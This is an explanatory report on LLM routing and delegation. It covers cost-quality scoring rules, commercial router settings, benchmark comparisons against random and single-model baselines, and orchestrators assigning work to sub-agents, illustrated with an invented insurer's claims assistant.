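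Most cascades rely on one of three kinds of check, according to *RLCascadeRouter* (2026). A confidence score measures how sure the model was of its answer. A consistency rule accepts an answer if several attempts or models agree. A quality estimator is a separate program that grades the answer, like the small model in *FrugalGPT*. Confidence and agreement checks cost less than a grade from a large model, but a model can repeatedly give the same wrong answer about an unusual policy with high confidence.

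In an ordinary cascade, each request starts with the cheapest model, even if that model is almost certain to fail. Dekoninck and colleagues built a system that can start with any model and skip others. After each answer, it applies the scoring rule again to decide whether to stop and, if not, which model to try next. They report gains of up to 14 percent on a benchmark of programming tasks. They also found that a cascade without a reliable check achieves little, whatever mix of models it contains.

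### Settings in current products

None of the main products has a setting for λ. Microsoft's model router, part of its Foundry cloud service, has three modes instead. Quality mode picks the model with the highest predicted quality, regardless of price. Balanced mode, the default, picks the cheapest model whose predicted quality is within a small margin of the best, for example 1 to 2 percent. Cost mode widens the margin to perhaps 5 to 6 percent. Microsoft recommends Quality for work such as legal review and Cost for large volumes of simple questions.

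These modes don't apply the λ rule, because the size of the saving doesn't affect which models count as close enough. On the insurer's average figures, the middle model is 7.6 percent worse than the strong one, so even Cost mode would choose the strong model, at five times the middle model's price. For the question about the form, all three models are within 1 percent of each other, so Balanced and Cost would both choose the cheap one. The margins work well for easy questions, but they don't account for cases where an 80 percent saving might justify a 7 percent loss.

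Operators can also restrict Microsoft's router to a subset of models, which new models don't join until someone adds them. Applications on the default setting could start using models that their developers never tested, because Microsoft updates the default pool without changing the router's version number. One such update in August 2026 removed four models and added two, according to InfoQ (2026).

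AWS's *Understanding intelligent prompt routing in Amazon Bedrock* describes a threshold called the "response quality difference". The operator picks exactly two models from the same family, names one as the fallback and sets the threshold. At 10 percent, the router leaves the fallback only if it predicts that the other model's answer will be at least 10 percent better. With the insurer's middle model as the fallback, the strong model's advantage is 8.2 percent, so the average request would stay with the middle model. The threshold doesn't include price, so the operator has to consider prices when setting it. For these two models, 10 percent corresponds to a λ of about 2.1 per dollar. If the strong model were cheaper, the same 10 percent would correspond to a higher λ.

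OpenRouter's automatic mode, like GitHub Copilot's, has kept its name while its rule changed. *Auto Router*, which documents the version that used Not Diamond, describes a dial from 0, which always picks the most capable model, to 10, which picks the cheapest. The default is 7. In August 2026 OpenRouter replaced that system with the one described in *Model Routing Powered by Wisdom of the Market*. The new router assigned each prompt to one of about 30 task types and looked up which models OpenRouter's customers had spent the most on for that type in the past seven days. The operator chose one of five cost tiers, with "low" as the default. OpenRouter's newer documentation describes another method, in which a small model rates each request and a policy weighs that rating against current prices, benchmark results and other factors.

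LiteLLM's adaptive router comes closest to the formula. The operator sets weights for quality and cost that must add up to 1, with defaults of 0.7 and 0.3. LiteLLM advises raising the quality weight if users complain and lowering it if the bill is too high. This is practical, but it works only if users notice bad answers. An application can also set a minimum quality tier for a single request, whatever the cost. The insurer could do this for every question about coverage.

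Operators should also find out what happens when the prediction fails. LiteLLM's router has an experimental option in which a model predicts how well a cheap model and a capable model would do. If the prediction is invalid, the router uses the capable model, which can raise the bill. When classification failed in OpenRouter's August version, the router sent the request to a default set of models, which might not suit the task.

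### The judgements inside the rule

Someone has to decide how much a correct answer is worth, and researchers have chosen very different values. In *LLMRank*, Agrawal and Gupta (2025) trained three versions of a router on benchmark questions, with λ set to 0, 1,000 and 100,000 per dollar. As λ rose, average quality on 5,193 test questions fell from 0.843 to 0.794, then 0.743, while the total bill fell from $5.78 to $1.41, then $0.83. They call the middle version "balanced", although a λ of 1,000 makes a correct answer worth a tenth of a cent. Zhou and colleagues gave some of their routers the equivalent of λ = 0.1, which makes a solved coding task worth $10.

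Neither value is a mistake, since nobody loses money when a router gets a benchmark question wrong. But a label like "balanced" means little until someone converts it into money. Agrawal and Gupta's method also builds λ and the prices into training, so an operator must retrain the router to change either.

Suppose a wrong answer about coverage costs the insurer $20 on average, in complaints and corrected payments. Then λ should be 1/20 = 0.05 for those questions, and the strong model is worth its extra 4 cents if its quality is just 0.002 higher than the middle model's. Price then has almost no influence on the choice, so nearly all the savings from routing would have to come from trivial questions. The insurer should therefore use a separate λ for each kind of request. The right value also depends on who pays for a wrong answer, which may not be the company that sets λ.

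The formula also doesn't define quality. Dekoninck and colleagues allow it to be accuracy, user preference or any other measure. Ong and colleagues used votes, LiteLLM's bandit uses users' thanks, and OpenRouter's August router used other customers' spending. Spending, like the download counts in HuggingGPT, measures popularity, and a popular model isn't necessarily correct. The insurer needs answers graded by someone who knows its policies. But AWS's router can't adjust to an application's own performance data, so an insurer that uses it can test whether the router's predictions suit its customers' questions but can't correct those predictions.

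Some requirements have to be applied before the router calculates any scores. If the insurer may not send customers' data outside Europe, it has to first remove every model that would receive the data elsewhere. Subtracting a penalty from such a model's score isn't enough, because a large enough lead in predicted quality would outweigh the penalty. If this limit rules out the strong model, the best available score at λ = 1 falls from 0.87 to 0.84.

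Products support such limits to different degrees. Microsoft's router stays within the geographic zone of its deployment. Microsoft also advises customers to have their security team approve the models and to use the subset as a "compliance gate". OpenRouter's router can exclude providers that retain data, but it isn't available through the company's EU routing, according to the current version of OpenRouter's *Auto Router*.

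OpenRouter lets an operator use patterns in the list of permitted models. The pattern "openai/gpt-5*" permits every model whose name begins with "openai/gpt-5", including any that OpenAI releases later, so an insurer that approves each model individually has to list exact names.

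## Testing a router against simple alternatives

A router is worth having only if its choices beat choices made without one. The invented insurer now has three models, a price for each and a scoring rule. If the router halved the insurer's monthly bill, that alone would not make the project a success, because sending a random half of the questions to the cheap model would cut the bill almost as much.

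### What each baseline rules out

The weakest baseline picks a model at random for each request. A router that can't beat it has learned nothing useful. Beating it proves little, though, because a pool often contains a few poor models and the router only has to avoid them.

A harder baseline to beat is sending every request to the single model with the highest average score. If a router is neither more accurate than this model nor cheaper at the same accuracy, the insurer should use the model alone.

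For each request, the oracle picks the cheapest model that answered correctly, using results known only in hindsight. No real router can match it, so it serves as a measure of how much there is to gain, not as a pass mark. If the oracle is only one percentage point more accurate than the best single model, even an excellent router can't improve on that model's accuracy by more than one point.

A router that uses the strong model more often will usually be more accurate, even if it chooses badly, so a fair comparison has to hold cost constant. A shuffled control does this by reassigning requests at random while sending each model the same number as the router did. If the control does as well as the router, the router's individual choices added nothing. An equal-cost mix picks at random between two good models, in proportions that make its total cost match the router's. It tests the router's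 pool of models as well as its choices, since the router may be sending requests to models that aren't worth using.

A router can pass one of these controls and fail the other. Suppose the insurer's router sends 70 percent of requests to the cheap model, 20 percent to the middle one and 10 percent to the strong one, and gets 80 percent of them right at an average cost of 0.84 cents per request. Based on the average quality figures, the shuffled control would get 75.2 percent right, so the router clearly chooses better than chance. But a weighted coin that picks the middle model four times in five, and the cheap one otherwise, would get 82 percent right at the same average cost.

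### Regret over three requests

A router's regret is the total reward it loses compared with the oracle across all requests. The reward for each request is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus λ times the cost. This has the same form as the scoring rule, with the actual result in place of the prediction. The table shows three invented requests with λ = 1.

| Request | Strong | Middle | Cheap | Router's pick | Regret |
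|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has my form arrived? | 0.950 | 0.990 | 0.998 | Cheap | 0 |
| Does the policy cover the old leak? | 0.950 | −0.010 | −0.002 | Strong | 0 |
| Which excess applies to a shared garage? | −0.050 | 0.990 | −0.002 | Strong | 1.040 |

All three models get the first request right, only the strong model gets the second right, and only the middle model gets the third right. The oracle scores 0.998 + 0.950 + 0.990 = 2.938. The router scores 1.898, so its regret is 1.040. It made the best choice for two of the three requests, yet always using the middle model would have scored 1.970, with a regret of 0.968. One wrong answer lowers the score by far more than the router gained by using the cheap model for the form.

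Calculating regret requires every model's answer to every request, so researchers measure it on saved answers instead of a live system.

### Gains over the best single model

In January 2026, Li, Zhang and colleagues published *LLMRouterBench*, the largest comparison of this kind. They collected answers from 33 models to questions from 21 datasets. The total is over 400,000 answers in their summary but 391,645 in their detailed count. For each of five splits, they trained each router on 70 percent of the questions and tested it on the rest.

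One part of the benchmark uses 20 small models of similar size, so that only accuracy matters. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026), a paper on the statistics of such comparisons, lists the average scores.

| Way of choosing | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.79 |
| RouterDC | 61.33 |
| Best single model | 68.01 |
| GraphRouter | 70.29 |
| EmbedLLM | 71.24 |
| MODEL-SAT | 71.88 |
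| Avengers | 71.94 |
| Best model for each dataset, in hindsight | 73.10 |
| Oracle | 91.64 |

RouterDC scores more than 12 points above random choice but nearly 7 points below the best single model, so using that model for every question would be better. The other four routers score within two points of each other, although they differ greatly in complexity. MODEL-SAT has about 14 billion trainable parameters, while Avengers has no neural network to train. It sorts questions into 64 groups of similar texts and uses the model that did best in each group.

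All four routers also score slightly lower than a method that chooses a model knowing only which dataset a question came from. Li and colleagues infer that the routers mostly recognise the subject, such as mathematics or code, and learn little about the individual question. If so, a table of the best model for each subject would provide most of the benefit.

The other part of the benchmark uses 13 leading models with very different prices. GPT-5 was the best single model. The best routers were up to 4 percent more accurate than GPT-5, or up to 31.7 percent cheaper at the same accuracy. Several other routers didn't beat it. The *FrugalGPT* cascade, which had cut costs by 98 percent on headlines about gold in 2023, struggled here to save money without losing accuracy.

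The 4 percent is probably more than an operator would get. Li and colleagues scored each router at its best-performing setting, and one router, Avengers-Pro, had 101 settings. An operator has to pick a setting before seeing the results. Reporting the best of many routers also overstates the gain, because some of the winner's lead is luck. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* examines how much gain a researcher can still certify after such a search. Several of the people behind the benchmark also built Avengers and Avengers-Pro.

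OpenRouter's automatic router scored 24.7 percent below GPT-5. The comparison is uneven because OpenRouter used its own, larger pool of models, which users could not change. But that pool included GPT-5, so customers would have received better answers by requesting GPT-5 directly. The result applies to the router that OpenRouter replaced in August 2026.

### Commercial routers at equal cost

Differences between pools also limit an earlier comparison. *RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 routers on 8,400 questions from 44 subject categories. Microsoft's router came first, the one inside GPT-5 came seventh and Not Diamond's came last. Not Diamond's router chose among 26 models, including expensive ones, while RouterDC had seven small ones, so the ranking partly reflects which models each router could use. The exact places also deserve little weight, because the overall order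 is supposed to follow an average over several rankings, but a router with an average rank of 4.50 appears below one with 5.67.

Comparing each router with the best model in its own pool avoids that problem. On this measure, most routers in Lu and colleagues' test relied heavily on their strongest model and saved little. Two did better, cutting costs by roughly 35 percent while losing less than 2 percent in accuracy. When Lu and colleagues reworded the questions and added typing errors, many routers, including commercial ones, often picked a different model.

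Wang, White and colleagues (2026) ran a newer and stricter test in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*. In late August 2026 they sent 800 benchmark questions to six routers in 14 settings, recorded which model each router picked, ran those models themselves and graded the answers. They compared each setting with a random mix of Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 that cost the same. The table shows nine of the settings.

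| Router and setting | Cost per 1,000 questions | Correct | Difference from equal-cost mix, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, balanced | $15.69 | 72.8% | −8.4 ± 2.6 |
| Microsoft, quality | $52.09 | 79.3% | −2.2 ± 1.9 |
| Not Diamond, cost | $22.91 | 72.5% | −8.8 ± 2.7 |
| Not Diamond, quality | $27.41 | 77.2% | −4.1 ± 2.2 |
| OpenRouter, medium cost band | $42.95 | 76.1% | −5.5 ± 2.1 |
| OpenRouter, highest cost band | $59.04 | 78.5% | −3.3 ± 2.0 |
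| Orca, adaptive | $29.23 | 71.0% | −10.5 ± 2.8 |
| Nadir, two models | $119.87 | 81.1% | −1.4 ± 1.1 |
| vLLM Semantic Router | $68.97 | 80.9% | −1.0 ± 1.8 |

No setting beat the random mix. Only the vLLM router, an open-source program, came close enough to count as a tie, and Wang and colleagues had fitted it to their own training questions. The mix answered 81.2 percent of questions correctly at $10 per 1,000 questions, a higher accuracy and lower cost than any row in the table.

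The main reason is that Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus 5 and cost 96 percent less, which left little for a router to improve. The baseline was also somewhat unfair, because Google had released Gemini 3.7 Flash less than two weeks before the test and some routers didn't offer it yet. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only the models available to each router, and still no router won. They chose their pair after measuring 26 models, which a customer can't easily do, but this hindsight is unlikely to explain gaps of 8 or 10 points.

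The router that Wang and colleagues built didn't beat the mix either, which makes it less likely that their paper is a sales pitch for their employer, Fastino Labs. They tested only single benchmark questions in English, so the results may not carry over to long conversations.

The difficulty of a question had little effect on which model most of the commercial routers chose. Wang and colleagues measured how well the strength of the chosen model tracked the difficulty of the question, on a scale from −1 to 1, and no router scored above 0.20. Many sent nearly all questions from one source to the same model. An insurer's router that worked this way would send every question that mentions coverage to the strong model, including trivial ones.

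The usual way of scoring routers partly encourages this. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is σ(θ − d), where θ is the model's ability, d is the question's difficulty and σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The gain from using the stronger model is then σ(θ₁ − d) − σ(θ₂ − d). With abilities of 2 and 0, the gain is 46 percentage points at a difficulty of 1, but only 4 points at −3, where both models nearly always succeed, and at 5, where both nearly always fail. A router that maximises accuracy for its budget should therefore send moderately hard questions to the stronger model and leave the hardest ones to the cheap model.

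Wang and colleagues want evaluations to reward routers for sending the hardest questions to the strong model, because they think users would want that model to try. They acknowledge that this is a judgement others may reject. For the insurer, a wrong answer from the strong model is no better than one from the cheap model. But the insurer should know that a router tuned in the usual way may send the hardest questions to the weakest model.

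LiteLLM's benchmark of its own routers shows how much the conclusions depend on the choice of control. The benchmark covers 300 prompts and three Gemini models. A language model from another provider compared each answer with the most expensive model's answer, so a score of 50 percent means equal quality.

| Strategy | Win rate | Exact answers correct, of 90 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most expensive model | 50.0% | 82 | $9.32 |
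| Router that matches similar questions | 46.8% | 82 | $3.89 |
| Always the cheapest model | 43.7% | 81 | $0.25 |
| Router that scores complexity | 41.5% | 71 | $3.89 |
| Shuffled control | 39.2% | 68 | $3.78 |

The shuffled control reassigns the complexity router's choices. The router beat this control by 2.3 points, which is within the margin of error, so LiteLLM, the router's vendor, reports that complexity scoring added no measurable value.

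The matching router's 7.7-point lead over the same control doesn't support LiteLLM's further claim that this router added value. The control inherits the complexity router's heavy use of the middle model, which did worse than the cheapest one at 14 times the cost. A fairer control would mix only the cheapest and the most expensive models. Sending about 40 percent of prompts at random to the expensive one would cost the same $3.89 and should win about 46.2 percent of comparisons, compared with the router's 46.8 percent. That difference is too small to be meaningful with only 300 prompts.

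### Questions that only one model gets right

Routers gain little, but with the small models in *LLMRouterBench*, the oracle scored almost 20 points above the best router. Li and colleagues attribute much of this gap to questions that only one or a few models answer correctly. On 410 of the test questions (11.9 percent), at most three of the 20 models were correct, and Avengers picked one of those models only 24.6 percent of the time. Li and colleagues see this as the main opportunity for better routers.

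Some of that opportunity probably comes from lucky guesses. If 20 models guessed independently on a question with four options, at least one would be right more than 99 percent of the time. The oracle's score would include that guess, though no router could have predicted it. Models don't guess independently, so the real effect is smaller, but each model answered each question only once, which isn't enough to separate luck from skill. When only one model is right, asking it the same question five more times would help, because repeated success would suggest a skill that a router could learn to predict.

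Choosing which models to include in the pool may matter more than finding these rare cases. When Li and colleagues added models, the oracle's score rose quickly at first and then hardly at all. A few models chosen for their high average accuracy gave a better oracle than the same number chosen at random, and could beat a larger random set. Wang and colleagues considered a hypothetical router that knew exactly how difficult each question was. With that router, two models came within one point of the best pool of any size. Every extra model also gives a real router another way to choose wrongly. Orca's router spread 800 questions over 96 models and had the lowest accuracy of the 14 settings.

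A pool of two is too small if models have different specialities. Wang and colleagues found only weak signs of this in their general questions, but Zhou and colleagues found strong signs in programming. Five models each led in at least one of nine kinds of coding task. In algorithm design, GLM-5 scored 47.2 percent, while Claude Opus 4.6, the best model overall, scored 25.4 percent. The insurer can't tell from either study whether one of its models is unusually good at, say, liability questions, so it has to compare the models on each type of question before it removes any.

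### Tasks unlike the training data

Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, CodeRouterBench, also tests routers on a kind of task they were not built on. It contains about 10,000 coding tasks with graded results from eight models. Researchers can build a router on 7,080 of them and test it on 2,919 others of the same nine kinds. A tenth kind, agentic programming, appears only in the final test. These tasks require a model to navigate a whole software project, edit several files and fix its own errors over many steps.

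| Way of choosing | Familiar kinds of task | Agentic tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 38.75% | 31.25% |
| Always Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.83% | 57.14% |
| Table of the best model for each kind | 47.50% | Not applicable |
| Lightweight trained routers | 46.16–47.26% | 8.93–21.43% |
| Bandits | 46.48–46.84% | 46.43–49.82% |
| ACRouter | 49.98% | 62.50% |
| Oracle | 57.00% | 75.89% |

On the familiar tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the router scored 41.41 percent without performance data, which was lower than the score from always using Opus. Telling it only the type of task didn't help, but giving it a table of each model's past scores raised its score to 47.74 percent. A program that looked up the best model in such a table scored 47.50 percent for less than half the total cost, so nearly all the improvement came from the table. Being good at a task doesn't make a model good at assigning it.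 Opus, the best coder on average, scored 39.27 percent as a router, barely more than random choice.

The lightweight trained routers did well on familiar tasks and were among the cheapest options, but they did worse than random choice on the agentic tasks. They had learned from short tasks that inexpensive models were usually good enough, and they kept choosing them for work those models couldn't do. One version of the router from *RouteLLM* scored 8.93 percent for a total of $9.50. Qwen3-Max used alone got the same score for $9.58, so the router probably sent it nearly everything.

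Zhou and colleagues' ACRouter can correct itself. A small language model and some fixed rules pick a model for each task, taking into account the graded results of the ten most similar earlier tasks. On the agentic tasks, ACRouter could therefore detect that a cheap model kept failing, which the trained routers could not do.

ACRouter's lead on familiar tasks is less certain. About 14.5 percent of GLM-5's answers were missing, and Zhou and colleagues counted them as failures. The lookup table relied on GLM-5 for algorithm design, and GLM-5's score there fell from 47.2 percent in the development data to 26.5 percent in the test. That drop alone lowered the table's overall score by about 2.3 points, nearly as much as ACRouter's lead of 2.5, though ACRouter may have lost points in the same way.

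A later result undercuts ACRouter's success on the agentic tasks too. When Zhou and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 by itself, it solved 75.00 percent of the tasks at a cost of $41.04, while ACRouter solved 62.50 percent at a cost of $52.97. The two runs may not cover the same tasks. The paper reports that GPT-5.4 solved 132 out of 176, but most of the other percentages are impossible with 176 tasks and fit 112 instead. Even so, a large improvement in one model can eliminate the advantage of a carefully built router.

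Wang and colleagues saw a similar weakness when they trained a program to predict how difficult a question was. On the kinds of question it had trained on, the correlation between predicted and true difficulty was 0.59. When they left a whole category out of the training data and tested on it, the correlation fell to 0.12. Ten times as much training data didn't improve the program's ability to rank questions within a single source when the category was unfamiliar.

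### A test for the claims assistant

None of these benchmarks contains insurance questions, so the insurer has to run its own test. It could take 1,000 real questions from past customers, remove personal details and have all three models answer each one. That costs $62 at the prices the insurer pays. Grading the 3,000 answers costs more, and claims staff should do it without knowing which model wrote them.

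The insurer should use some of the questions to tune the router and keep the rest, perhaps 600, for the final test. Before looking at the results, it should write down the router's target, for example half the cost of the strong model with no more than one extra wrong answer per 100 questions. LiteLLM recommends setting the target first, but such targets are hard to meet. In LiteLLM's own figures, neither setting of its matching router achieved, with 95 percent confidence, both a win rate of at least 45 percent and a saving of at least 50 percent.

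The saved answers are enough to calculate every baseline: each model alone, the best model for each type of question, the shuffled control, the equal-cost mix and the oracle. Costs have to include the tokens that models use for reasoning. Response times also matter, because few customers would wait four minutes for an answer about a form. Li and colleagues estimated that two models with similar accuracy and cost took 32 and 262 seconds to respond.

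A test of 600 questions can't detect small differences. Wang and colleagues used 800, and their margins of error were mostly around 2 points. A wrong answer to a coverage question costs this insurer $20, so a one-point drop in accuracy over 10,000 such questions means 100 more wrong answers and a loss of $2,000, four times the cost of using the strong model for all of them. Unless the insurer can afford a much larger test, it should keep the strong model for coverage questions and use the router only where mistakes cost little.

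The insurer should also test the router on types of question left out of tuning. For example, it could tune the router without any travel claims, then test it on travel claims alone. If the router does worse there than the best single model, the insurer needs a fallback, such as sending any question unlike those in the tuning data to the strong model. The insurer could also reword a hundred questions and check whether the router still picks the same models. This takes little extra work because nobody has to grade the answers.

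If the router only ties with a simpler method, such as a table of the best model for each type of question, the insurer should choose the simpler one.

The result holds only for the models and prices in the test. When a price changes, the insurer can recalculate all the costs from the saved answers. A new or updated model has to answer the same questions, and staff have to grade only its answers. Changes inside a commercial router, such as updates to Microsoft's default pool, are harder to notice. To catch them, the insurer can send the same few hundred questions through the router every week and count how many go to each model. If those counts shift suddenly, the insurer should repeat the full test with recent questions added, since customers ask about different things after a storm.

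## Letting an agent assign work to other models

A router picks a model for an existing request. An orchestrator splits a task into parts, writes a request for each sub-agent and, in some systems, also picks the model that the sub-agent runs on. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this approach suits open-ended work, where nobody can list the parts in advance. It also adds ways to fail, because even a well-chosen model can receive a badly written request.

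### One delegation, step by step

Suppose the invented insurer turns its claims assistant into an orchestrator that runs on the strong model. A customer writes that her ceiling has collapsed and that a surveyor thinks the leak began before she moved in. She asks whether her policy covers the damage.

The orchestrator has her message and a short description of each sub-agent, such as "reads policy documents" or "looks up claim records". It delegates by calling a tool. In *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), each call contains the name of a model, the text of the sub-task and a budget in dollars. For her message, the orchestrator might name the middle model, write "Does this policy cover water damage from a leak?" and allow 5 cents. In a system with a default model, it would leave out the name.

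The sub-agent starts without any of the earlier conversation. *SearchSwarm* (2026), which describes a research agent of this kind, says that a sub-agent gets context only through the written brief. Here, the brief leaves out the date when the leak began, so the sub-agent finds the clause on leaks and reports that the policy covers the damage. That report correctly answers the brief but not the intended question.

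The orchestrator sees only the sub-agent's report, so it has to judge the work from that. *SearchSwarm* requires reports to cite a source for every important conclusion. If the insurer also requires this, the orchestrator can open the cited clause and find that it excludes leaks from before the policy began. It can then send a fuller brief to the same model, escalate to the strong model or answer the question itself. Without a limit on retries, it could keep sending the work back for a long time.

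### Who picks the model, and which limits apply

In many frameworks the developer still picks the model. Docker's *OpenRouter*, a page of documentation for the company's agent framework, shows a configuration file with the model's name written under the agent's. The same file can cap the length of each answer. Deep Agents, a framework from LangChain, also takes a base model from the developer's code, as Tangedipalli and Singh (2026) show in *How many of your agent's calls actually need a frontier model?*

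Kimi-Code, an open-source framework from Moonshot AI, leaves more decisions to the orchestrating model. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used it to test delegation. The orchestrator decided whether and when to delegate, and to which type of sub-agent. But it could choose only from types that people had written, each with its own instructions and list of permitted tools.

Shivam's *AI agents are changing how companies choose* reports that OpenAI's Agents SDK lets one agent hand a task to another along with the relevant part of the conversation. Passing on that context might have preserved the date in the insurer's example. Google's Agent Development Kit supports both predictable pipelines and agents that delegate to one another. Shivam also describes an "advisor" pattern from Anthropic, in which a stronger model sets the strategy and smaller models carry it out, so a fixed rule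 determines which model fills each role.

The orchestrating model has the most freedom in research systems. In *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), it writes each sub-agent's role and picks that agent's tools and model from a pool with descriptions.

Developers can limit how much agents delegate and how long they run. Gao, Wang and colleagues allowed ten delegations per task. Ding and colleagues limited each agent to 100 steps and two hours, and stopped any run that repeated a tool call six times in a row. These caps can still allow a lot of work. Kimi-Code lets 128 sub-agents run at once by default, so with a limit of 100 steps per agent, a single round of delegation could take 12,800 steps. An operator who wants to control spending needs a spending cap for the whole task.

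### Counting cost over the whole task

Delegating a task costs more than the price of the sub-agent's model, because the orchestrator also has to write the brief and check the result. Suppose this takes one 5-cent request to the insurer's strong model per attempt. The table reuses the earlier routing example's invented chances of a correct answer about the leak. It assumes that the orchestrator recognises wrong answers and retries until it gets a right one, with the same chance each time, so the average number of attempts is 1 divided by that chance.

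| Sub-agent's model | Price of the model | Price with orchestrator | Chance of a correct answer | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | $0.05 | $0.10 | 0.88 | $0.114 |
| Middle | $0.01 | $0.06 | 0.70 | $0.086 |
| Cheap | $0.002 | $0.052 | 0.45 | $0.116 |

The cheap model's price is 4 percent of the strong model's, but a correct answer from it costs slightly more than one from the strong model. The middle model is the best value.

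The assumption about retries makes the cheap model look better than it is, since a model that misreads a clause once will probably misread it again. If the cheap model fails twice and the orchestrator then gets the right answer from the strong one, the total cost is 20.4 cents, compared with 10 cents for calling the strong model first.

### Changing models in the middle of a task

NVIDIA's open-source library NeMo Switchyard is a router that can reconsider which model to use before each model call an agent makes, based on what has happened since the last call. Other software still has to split the task and assign the parts.

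NVIDIA describes several ways of doing this. One, the stage router, chooses a model based on the agent's recent tool activity. Severe errors, repeated unproductive steps or long exploration make it more likely to send the next call to the more capable model, while steady edits, especially after tests have passed, make the cheaper one more likely. If the signals are unclear, the router can call a language model to judge. Another, the escalation router, starts every task on the cheap model and has a judge model assess each turn. In the setup that Tangedipalli and Singh tested, two bad verdicts in a row moved the task permanently to the expensive model.

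NVIDIA claims, based on its internal benchmarks, that Switchyard maintains "frontier-level accuracy" and cuts the cost of completing a task to nearly a third of what Claude Opus 4.8 costs alone. It also reports a smaller saving from Cognition, a partner that makes a coding agent. Stage routing between Opus 5 and Kimi K2.7 cost about 28 percent less than Opus 5 alone and scored 2.8 points lower.

LangChain is also a partner, but Tangedipalli and Singh published enough detail to check what the escalation router added. They ran 145 multi-step tasks with it.

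| Setup | Cost of each completed task | Cost of a full run | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning alone | 0.6 cents | $0.72 | 77.7% |
| Escalation router | 2.6 cents | $3.00 | 80.0% |
| Opus 4.8 alone | 9.2 cents | $11.45 | 86.0% |

The router cut costs by 74 percent but lowered accuracy by 6 points. Giving a random 21 percent of the tasks to Opus and the rest to Nemotron would also cost $3.00 and should get about 79.5 percent right, half a point less than the router. That difference is too small to be meaningful, since accuracy varied by about 2.7 points between runs. Tangedipalli and Singh say they can't claim that routing beat the cheap model here, and they recommend Nemotron alone for similar tasks when cost is the priority. They add that the tasks were too easy to show much benefit from routing.

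The judge accounted for 21 percent of the routed spending. Tangedipalli and Singh suggest checking whether a judge can pay for itself by dividing its cost by the price difference between the two models. The result is the share of the work the cheap model must handle for routing to break even with using only the expensive model. If the invented insurer paid a judge 1 cent per request to choose between its strong and cheap models, that share would be 21 percent. For its middle and cheap models, it would be 125 percent, so routing could never save money.

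A judge also needs to receive the user's request. Classmethod's *Automatically routing Slack agent requests with NeMo Switchyard* describes a setup where the agent's standing instructions, about 50,000 characters long, came first in the judge's input, which was cut off at about 16,000 characters. The user's request never reached the judge, but the router kept picking models anyway.

### Whether to delegate at all

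Ding and colleagues tested whether orchestrators delegate at the right time. They sorted 166 office and research tasks into 89 where sub-agents should help and 77 where one agent was efficient enough. The table shows how often six of their eight models delegated in each group.

| Orchestrating model | Delegated when useful | Delegated when unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.2% | 93.5% |
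| GLM-5.3 | 91.1% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 84.3% | 59.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.7% | 29.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 49.5% | 16.8% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 20.3% | 9.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol delegated almost everything and showed no sign of telling the two groups apart. The other models did better, but none was both willing to delegate and selective about it. The researchers sorted the groups by their own judgement, favouring delegation wherever work can run in parallel, so the column on useful delegation is more debatable.

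Needless delegation was expensive. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $4.20 more per task with sub-agents available than when working alone, and it solved fewer tasks. Qwen3.8-Max cost $1.00 more per task with sub-agents available, but the share of tasks it solved rose by 10.2 percentage points. Kimi K3 improved by the same amount and cost 40 cents less per task, though it may have benefited from running in its maker's framework.

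Some of these gains have little to do with delegation. Across all eight models, Ding and colleagues counted 625 cases where the setup with sub-agents did better than the single agent, and in 305 of them the orchestrator had done the whole task itself. Different instructions may have led it to a shorter solution, or the second run may have gone better by chance.

Ding and colleagues also gave DeepSeek V4 Flash the ideal delegation plan for each task. It followed the plans closely and solved about as many tasks as it did alone. Their efficiency and cost scores imply that, on the tasks it solved, it took about 13 percent fewer steps in sequence but cost 3.2 times as much. So the benefit of even good delegation is mostly speed, which isn't worth the extra cost for an insurer whose customers can wait a minute for an answer.

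Other tests also found little or no consistent benefit from delegation. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of accounting work, Claude Fable 5 used sub-agents in 89 percent of its runs when the framework offered them, but its score changed by less than a point. The paper attributes heavy delegation to the model's preference, since the models that delegated most were not the ones that gained. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent gain in accuracy on search tasks. On questions about events after the orchestrator's training data ended, delegation could make the answers much worse, while the same model did much better if it used the search tools directly. One recurring cause was that the orchestrator distorted the question when it passed it on.

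### Which model gets the work

There is much less evidence on whether orchestrators pick the right model. A model's training ends before the newest models are released, so it should contain little information about them, but no experiment seems to have isolated how this affects its choices. The closest is *DecisionBench*, in which each of 11 models could delegate to the others. Gao, Wang and colleagues first measured every model's performance on seven skills, such as retrieving information. They then checked how often an orchestrator picked the model that had scored highest on the skill it seemed to need.

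| Information about the other models | Picked the best one |
|---|---|
| Names only | 14.2% |
| Vendors' claims and public leaderboards, in the prompt | 7.5% |
| Reviews written by two outside models, in the prompt | 15.5% |
| Measured results, in the prompt | 20.8% |
| Measured results, only on request | 29.5% |

With ten other models to choose from, random picks would be right 10 percent of the time, so the names alone helped little. Vendors' claims and leaderboards seem to have been worse than no information. The measured results helped most when the orchestrator had to look them up, perhaps because a long list in the prompt makes it more likely to pick a familiar name. The exact percentages are uncertain because the last row covers only 122 delegations. Some of the skill records come from as few as 11 tasks, so the "best" model may have scored highest by chance.

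Better picks didn't improve the final results, which were statistically the same in all five conditions. The orchestrators delegated less than once every two tasks on average, so most outcomes didn't depend on the pick. *SwarmBench*, by contrast, requires the orchestrator to delegate all the work. There, Gao, Jin and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 three kinds of advice drawn from earlier runs, including profiles of how each model had performed. Removing the profiles lowered the score by 2.5 points on average, more than removing either of the other kinds. That fits the earlier finding that performance statistics help a model route tasks, but each of the four task types had only 50 examples.

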